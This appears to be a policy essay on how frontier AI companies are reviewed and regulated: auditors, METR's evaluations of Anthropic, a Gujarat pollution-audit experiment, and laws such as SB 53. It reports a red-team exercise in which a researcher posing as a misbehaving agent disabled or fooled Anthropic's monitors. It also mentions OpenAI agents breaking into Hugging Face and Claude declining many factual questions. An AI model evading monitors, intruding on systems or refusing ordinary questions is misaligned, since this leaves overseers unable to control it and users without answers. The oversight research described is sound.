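A company's own staff have the best access and can act fastest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously. But employees often own shares in the company, and managers can ignore them. Overseers can also leave their powers unused. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not.

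Rival developers have the expertise to find each other's weak points. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share information about threats and publish guidance on testing, but the Forum does not judge whether members have followed their safety frameworks. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to peer review by testing each other's released models and publishing the results. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

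In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed a wider version in which the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones would test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have a motive to exaggerate each other's faults, or to agree to go easy on one another, much as allied governments do in the UN human rights review. Publishing the test questions and results would let others check for both.

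Paid auditors have more staff than non-profits, but they also need to keep their clients. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, and says that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they assess nor depend on it. Yet in December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. An evaluator with this kind of partnership could lose much more than its audit fee by writing a harsh report.

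### Outsiders

METR relies on donors, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Its main limitation is its small size. It supplied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks for that assessment. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that describes METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" and unable to keep up with companies' safety claims.

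Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that non-profits lack. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test new models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Several governments' institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on common testing methods but does not review companies. In November 2026, countries and companies signed a declaration in Paris, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. It recognises that the network can help make results comparable, but gives the network no new powers.

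The OECD runs a reporting framework for the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. Companies answer a common set of questions about risk, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations had filed by April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The shared questions make companies easier to compare than their safety frameworks do, because each framework is organised differently. Nobody checks the answers, which is also the main weakness of the biological weapons declarations, but unlike those declarations, the reports are open to anyone.

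The AI Safety Index fills part of that gap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, gathers evidence about each company and asks a panel of experts to grade the companies on it. In the December 2025 edition, the best of eight companies received a C+. Journalists can report a grade more easily than a long safety document, and a company may want to beat its rivals. But the index can't distinguish a company with poor security from one that keeps good security secret. The institute also changes its criteria between editions, so a better grade does not always mean a company has improved.

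### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a new American reviewer modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the new body choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model. Companies would at first volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that companies could not train their models to pass.

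Hassabis wanted his proposed watchdog to start work before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing it. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a model from its first day.

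The voluntary stage has some gaps. Access of "up to" 30 days has no minimum, so a company could hand over a model the day before launch. A company that dislikes the findings could also leave, whereas a stockbroker generally has to belong to FINRA to deal with the public. The tests would come too late to prevent accidents like the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened while companies were still testing their models. The proposal does not specify whether the body would publish its results, which would matter a great deal if publicity were its only sanction.

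### A review from start to finish

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how outsiders examined Anthropic's conclusion about the risk.

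On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document that included the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some data on whether AI was speeding up its research. The two sides discussed it in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April.

Most of the objections concerned the survey. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 per cent would tick the same box as someone who thought it was 1 per cent. The wording also suggested that Anthropic did not expect the model to have this ability.

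Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR also thought Anthropic was asking about the wrong danger, because AI that could not replace researchers might still speed up progress dramatically by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

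Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey and to mention that the improvements were "modest". It therefore published two reviews on 8 May, one of the original report and one of the report as it would read with these corrections. The corrections removed only two of METR's objections. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the reviews but did neither.

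METR had found an error that no reader of the public report could have noticed. But the review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which customers had been using for three months. By then Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

The review may have had more influence on what came next. METR had recommended tracking metrics such as research spending, and that autumn it got access to Anthropic's internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use.

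### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

METR found faults in Anthropic's case partly because it did not depend on the company for income. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this kind of independence matters. Plants that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most chose and paid their own auditor. They paid less for an average audit than the measurements should have cost, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of them. This was despite rules that required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

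Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 plants that these private firms audited in two industrial regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half had a new one with four changes:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Pay:** auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
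- **Rechecks:** another team made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how well their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, often putting them just below it. For one air pollutant, they reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system made false passes 80 per cent less likely. Pollution from the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the normal variation between readings. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, reduced their pollution the most.

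Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly about plants that had not chosen them. Better incentives therefore improved reporting without the need to find more honest auditors. But the researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### Would it work for AI companies?

Six AI companies have promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator by the end of December 2026. If each chooses and pays its own, they will have the same conflict of interest that corrupted audits in Gujarat. One auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones.

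A central pool would be fairly easy to copy. The six companies could pay into a fund, and another body, perhaps the one Hassabis proposes, could appoint the auditors and set their fees. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can do the work and some already have ties to a developer. But even choosing at random among three qualified auditors would stop a company from picking the most lenient one.

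Rechecks would work for some claims. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model refuses to help make a weapon, or confirm that a security control is switched on. But it could not measure the chance of a catastrophe the way Gujarat's inspectors could measure smoke, and two honest auditors might estimate it very differently.

The experiment also had a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The plants presumably reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. The White House accord has no such penalties, so more honest audits of AI companies might have less effect. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, including requiring companies to fix the problems the testers find.

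An evaluator that turns down a company's money is still not fully independent, because the company controls its access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but each could withdraw silently before agreeing to the release of its private information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". A central pool for AI auditors would therefore need to come with a right of access that companies could not withdraw after a bad report.

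### What outsiders can check for themselves

Not every promise requires an auditor with a staff pass. The table separates common claims by the evidence needed to test them.

| Claim | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| **The company published its framework or test results on time** | The company's website |
| **A released model refuses to help make weapons** | Use of the model, and experts to write the questions and judge the answers |
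| **Thieves could not easily steal the model weights** | Security records and permission to attempt a break-in |
| **The company monitors the AI agents its staff use** | Internal logs, and permission to try to fool the monitors |
| **An unreleased model is below a danger threshold** | The model itself, preferably without its filters |

Researchers and campaigners can check the first two at little cost, and a company cannot stop them from publishing their findings. The other three cover many of the most serious risks.

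One test of monitoring shows how much inside access can add. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning the monitors can read, would find it very hard to do the same.

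Reviewers with inside access can also find that a company is less certain than its public statements suggest. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than double, while the private version gave a central estimate just below double and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR could report the difference because it had seen both versions.

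### How quickly a review goes out of date

A review describes the models that existed when it was carried out. METR's "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gives a rough idea of how quickly models' abilities change. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. By November 2026, the best public models had reached a horizon of roughly 27 hours. That figure is how long the task takes a person, and a model may finish it much faster.

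*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length | Where this interval appears |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 1.8 times | Hassabis's updates to the tests; Anthropic's shortest gap between Risk Reports |
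| **6 months** | 3.2 times | Anthropic's longest gap between Risk Reports |
| **1 year** | 10 times | Biological weapons declarations |
| **5 years** | About 100,000 times | National climate plans |

A reviewer who returned after five years would probably find a different technology, though the last figure is not a forecast. It would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 1,400 years of full-time work, and the trend could break long before then.

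The horizon is also a poor measure of risk. Its tasks have answers that are easy to check, whereas METR found that AI agents were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement, which a model would need to evade human control. Risk also depends on who can use a model, what it tries to do and which safeguards surround it. A model with a longer horizon and good filters may be safer than an older one without them. A small gain in ability could also remove the last obstacle for a would-be attacker. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the trend as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce, which also reads too much into a measure of software tasks.

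Even prompt reviews can lag well behind the best models. On 5 November, METR published its review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. If the trend in time horizons held, the time horizon of the best models had roughly doubled between those dates.

### Fixed dates or new models?

If reviews happen on fixed dates, a company can't postpone one by calling a new model a minor update, and reviewers can plan their work. A periodic review can also cover everything a company is doing, including its use of unreleased models, which is why METR organised its Frontier Risk Report this way. But a company may start using a much stronger model the day after a review ends.

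If a new model triggers the review instead, the reviewer can report findings before the public gets the model. But the reviewer then has to work to a launch deadline, and the company decides when the review period starts. A trigger tied to release also misses models that the company never releases.

Anthropic combines the two. Besides its regular Risk Reports, it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks in certain areas. However, Anthropic does these analyses itself and decides which models need one.

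Outside reviews could follow the same pattern, but with triggers that leave less to the company's judgement, such as the computing power used in training or a score on an agreed benchmark. Reviewers could keep a three-monthly check brief if little had changed and save longer investigations for models that met a trigger. Even this schedule would require far more evaluators than METR has now.

### The case for secrecy

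Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Anthropic points out that malicious people could use some of it, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Keeping commercial secrets can also serve safety, because if a report explained how Anthropic had sped up its research, rivals could speed up too.

Sharing secrets with evaluators is risky because attackers can then steal them from the evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models.

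Anthropic lets evaluators read private evidence and publish their conclusions. In its November assessment, METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what was missing, but they still had to take the central judgement largely on trust. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Because that range is so wide, a second evaluator should read the same evidence and reach its own conclusion before seeing METR's.

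Someone other than the company could also rule on disputed redactions. Whoever decides what is too dangerous to publish can also hide what is just embarrassing. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment on whether its redactions are reasonable, but Anthropic decides what to redact. A government institute with the right security clearance could settle disagreements without making the evidence public.

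Companies could also publish some secrets after a delay, such as details of a training run, which will help rivals less a year later. Instructions that help someone make a weapon stay dangerous, so a delay would not make them safe to publish. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* describes a more graduated approach, in which companies would share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges that a duty to disclose risks could discourage companies from looking for them.

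Chemical companies faced a similar problem when governments negotiated inspections of their plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access" in challenge inspections, so a plant can cover sensitive equipment or switch off computer screens, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is not breaking the treaty. An AI company could similarly let evaluators run their own tests on its computers and take away the results, while keeping its model weights and training methods in-house.

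## Do voluntary commitments lead to law or delay it?

Companies can withdraw any access they grant voluntarily, so only a law can give evaluators a secure right to inspect them. Supporters argue that pledges bring such laws closer by showing legislators which rules work. Critics reply that pledges let politicians treat the problem as solved, which reduces the pressure to legislate. There is some evidence for both views. California, New York and the EU have turned parts of company safety frameworks into law, while Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on rules for frontier AI.

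### From framework to statute

In 2024 Karnofsky thought regulation might follow voluntary commitments starting around late 2026. It came sooner in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and the law took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that it builds on the companies' voluntary practice. Its findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that some reported too little to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act to match California's law, repeats the passage almost word for word. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

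SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow frameworks that cover ten subjects, including risks from models that only their staff use.

The states also adopted the idea of thresholds. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Each company decides what abilities would make a model pose such a risk. Neither state requires a company to stop if a model crosses the company's threshold, so any promise to pause depends on how the company has worded it.

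The legal rules on incident reporting are based less on the voluntary commitments. The Seoul text, for example, set no deadline for telling a government about an accident. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both require a company to warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did that year, must show that it meets the same legal duties by other means.

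Signatories to the Code must define risk levels and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they will often need safety measures that are at least state of the art. The research centre CSET considers this minimum far above current industry practice. The Code therefore kept more of the original frameworks' substance than the American laws did.

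| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Company publishes it and must comply | Same, with more detail | Company gives it to the EU's AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| **Thresholds** | Company sets them | Company sets them | Company sets them, but may proceed only if risk is acceptable |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; longer for some other harms |
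| **Enforceable from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new office in the financial regulator oversees the law | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
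| **Weakening a framework** | Allowed, if the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Same | Allowed only if the framework still meets the legal duties |

### What a company can still take back

Under SB 53, a company that finds a promise in its framework inconvenient can remove it, explain why and comply with the weaker version. The 30-day rule makes it harder to do this unnoticed, and a company that misrepresents how well it follows its framework risks a penalty. But the state cannot reject a new version for being less strict than the old one.

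A company can also keep its legal promises separate from its voluntary ones. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic probably did not have to change the framework when it dropped the promise to pause from the scaling policy in February 2026. A company could put its ambitious promises only in the voluntary policy, which nobody enforces, so that the state could hold it only to modest ones.

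The penalties also vary widely. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. For a company that size, publicity and legal costs would probably matter more than California's fine.

The EU can do more than impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. Before then, it held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. These resembled the facilitative reviews that Hale described, except that the companies knew compulsory powers were coming.

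### The first tests

Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a developer under these rules by early December 2026. The clearest allegation came in September, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires a company to publish summaries of such assessments by the time it releases a model, so the group could allege that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its promise. But only the Attorney General can sue under that part of the law.

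SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts loss of control as a reportable incident if somebody dies or is injured, and property damage generally has to exceed $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called the narrower law a mistake. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

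California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case could affect companies' behaviour more than the reporting rules do, because it concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models.

The EU may have trouble with definitions too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" is worded for finished AI systems, not for the models inside them. LawAI argues that the Commission should read the definition in light of its purpose, but a company facing a fine could argue for the literal wording.

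### What lawmakers left out

The content of these laws supports the view that pledges serve as prototypes for legislation. The history of the bills is less favorable to pledges, because legislators mostly kept requirements that companies already met and removed those that companies did not.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, which would have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. His stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, not that companies had already made voluntary promises. He then set up the expert group whose report shaped SB 53.

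An early version of SB 53 also included yearly audits. The California State Assembly planned to start them in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law omitted them. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of internal models confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

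The same happened in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version drops the ban and has much lower penalties.

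New York's law, unlike California's, creates an oversight office that is funded by large developers and can write further reporting rules without new legislation. The law's requirements could therefore become stricter even if companies' own frameworks do not.

Supporters of SB 53 see its modesty as a strength. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and public bodies checking their claims. This approach is close to pledge and review with legal penalties. It will lead to better laws only if officials study the reports and legislators act on them. California's emergency services office must produce yearly summaries of incidents from January 2027, but a summary would mislead legislators if it left out break-ins because the law did not cover them.

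### The accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have made review of frontier models mandatory. The timing fits the theory that pledges delay law, since senators could now cite an alternative that required no legislation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the voluntary approach as a step towards self-regulation.

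The timing does not prove that the accord stopped the bill. Trump's administration had opposed strict AI rules long before the accord, and it also aimed to prevent states from writing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

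An override would matter most if Congress did not replace the state laws, because following their frameworks would then be voluntary for companies again, at least in the United States. SB 53 already allows a milder alternative, in which California can accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

Some federal bills have also taken their content from the pledges. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to what its employees have. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backed a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require companies to admit such evaluators. A company that has already agreed to embedded evaluators has less reason to resist a law that makes its rivals accept them too.

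### Anthropic's bill and the charge of capture

Anthropic's proposals show how much can change between a policy paper and a bill. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for compulsory risk reports and independent evaluation, and said that any override of state laws should be "surgical". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would hire evaluators with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one, much as random assignment did in Gujarat. A federal agency could block risky models, and Congress would override state law only with rules at least as strict.

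In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

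The dispute over overriding state laws is partly about whether a federal law should let states such as California set stricter rules. Barring stricter state rules would spare companies from following many different laws, but it would also fix the national standard at whatever Congress could agree on, which might be little more than what companies already do.

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic had voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

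David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

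The charge has some merit. Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants to make compulsory, so the law would burden it less than it would burden a rival starting from scratch. A waiting period could also protect a company that is ahead, because competitors could not use a sudden advance in automated research to overtake it. But the proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic chose for itself, and a leading company would have to leave the strongest models idle.

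Companies can also capture regulation by keeping rules weak, a danger that Sacks's objection does not cover. The October draft gives more reason to worry about this than the November essay does. Legislators could guard against both kinds of capture by exempting small developers, as California did, and by letting states set stricter rules.

### Self-regulation without sanctions

The chemical industry has been trying to regulate itself for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies came under pressure to prove that they could operate safely. At the end of the 1980s, the main American trade association made its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care, which included codes on subjects such as preventing pollution and accidents. The association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

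King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a public register of toxic releases to follow about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's emissions with what was typical for its size and type of business. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation.

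Firms chose whether to join, so the study cannot prove that membership slowed any firm's progress. The companies also reported their own emissions. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared code and pressure from fellow members are enough. King and Lenox could detect the problem only because a 1986 law had required both members and non-members to disclose their releases. SB 53 could allow similar studies of AI companies if their reports become detailed enough to compare.

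In the mid-2000s the association began to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems. This made it harder to claim membership while ignoring the codes. But an auditor could confirm that a company had a sound procedure for reducing pollution without confirming that pollution had fallen. Companies also hired their own auditors. King and Lenox's data end too early to show whether certification helped.

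The programme also helped delay a law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill to make chemical plants assess their vulnerability and use safer methods where practicable. The trade association opposed the bill and promoted a new Responsible Care security code instead. The bill did not pass, and Congress did not authorise federal security rules for chemical plants until 2006. The industry might have defeated the bill without the code, but the code gave the industry's allies in Congress an alternative to support.

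### The biological weapons talks of 2001

Declarations can also supply the content of a law that governments then fail to adopt. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had exchanged yearly declarations for eight years when they began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. By spring 2001, Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat chairing the talks, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required declarations on many of the same subjects, such as defence research and high-security laboratories. International staff would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

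The United States rejected the text in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat, and that their visits could expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. Other governments also had reservations, but most were willing to continue. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed. That autumn the United States proposed national laws and voluntary measures instead, and in December it tried to end the group's negotiating mandate.

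The voluntary declarations did not cause the collapse, since the American objections concerned inspections. But they had not helped prepare for inspections either, because nobody had used them to practise checking a laboratory. AI evaluators are now getting some of that practice at checking by working inside companies. Another difference is that California's legislature could pass SB 53 over OpenAI's opposition, whereas the biological weapons talks needed the agreement of the government most opposed to the text. An international AI agreement would probably face the same difficulty with the United States or China.

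### How to tell help from hindrance

The order of events is poor evidence of whether voluntary commitments lead to law or delay it. A law that follows a pledge might have passed sooner without it, and a bill that fails after a pledge might have failed anyway. Researchers could learn more by comparing provisions within the same bill, recording which ones companies had already tried voluntarily and which survived successive drafts. If the tried provisions survived more often, the pledges may have helped them become law, or companies may have blocked anything they weren't already doing. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know whether companies stopped opposing a provision after trying it.

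Researchers could look for evidence of delay among legislators who supported a bill and then changed their minds. If those legislators cited a new pledge, and lobbying records showed that companies had offered it to turn them against the bill, the bill probably lost votes because of the pledge. If the legislators had opposed every earlier bill, the pledge probably made little difference.

Audits will be a good test in 2027 of whether the accord leads to law or delays it. The auditors that six companies must hire under the accord should supply some of the auditing capacity that California's legislators found lacking. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, so bills that stalled this year may get another chance. The accord will have helped if the six companies then support compulsory audits, or at least stop fighting them. But they could instead tell Congress that the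 auditors they chose themselves make a law unnecessary, in which case the accord will have delayed legislation, as critics feared.
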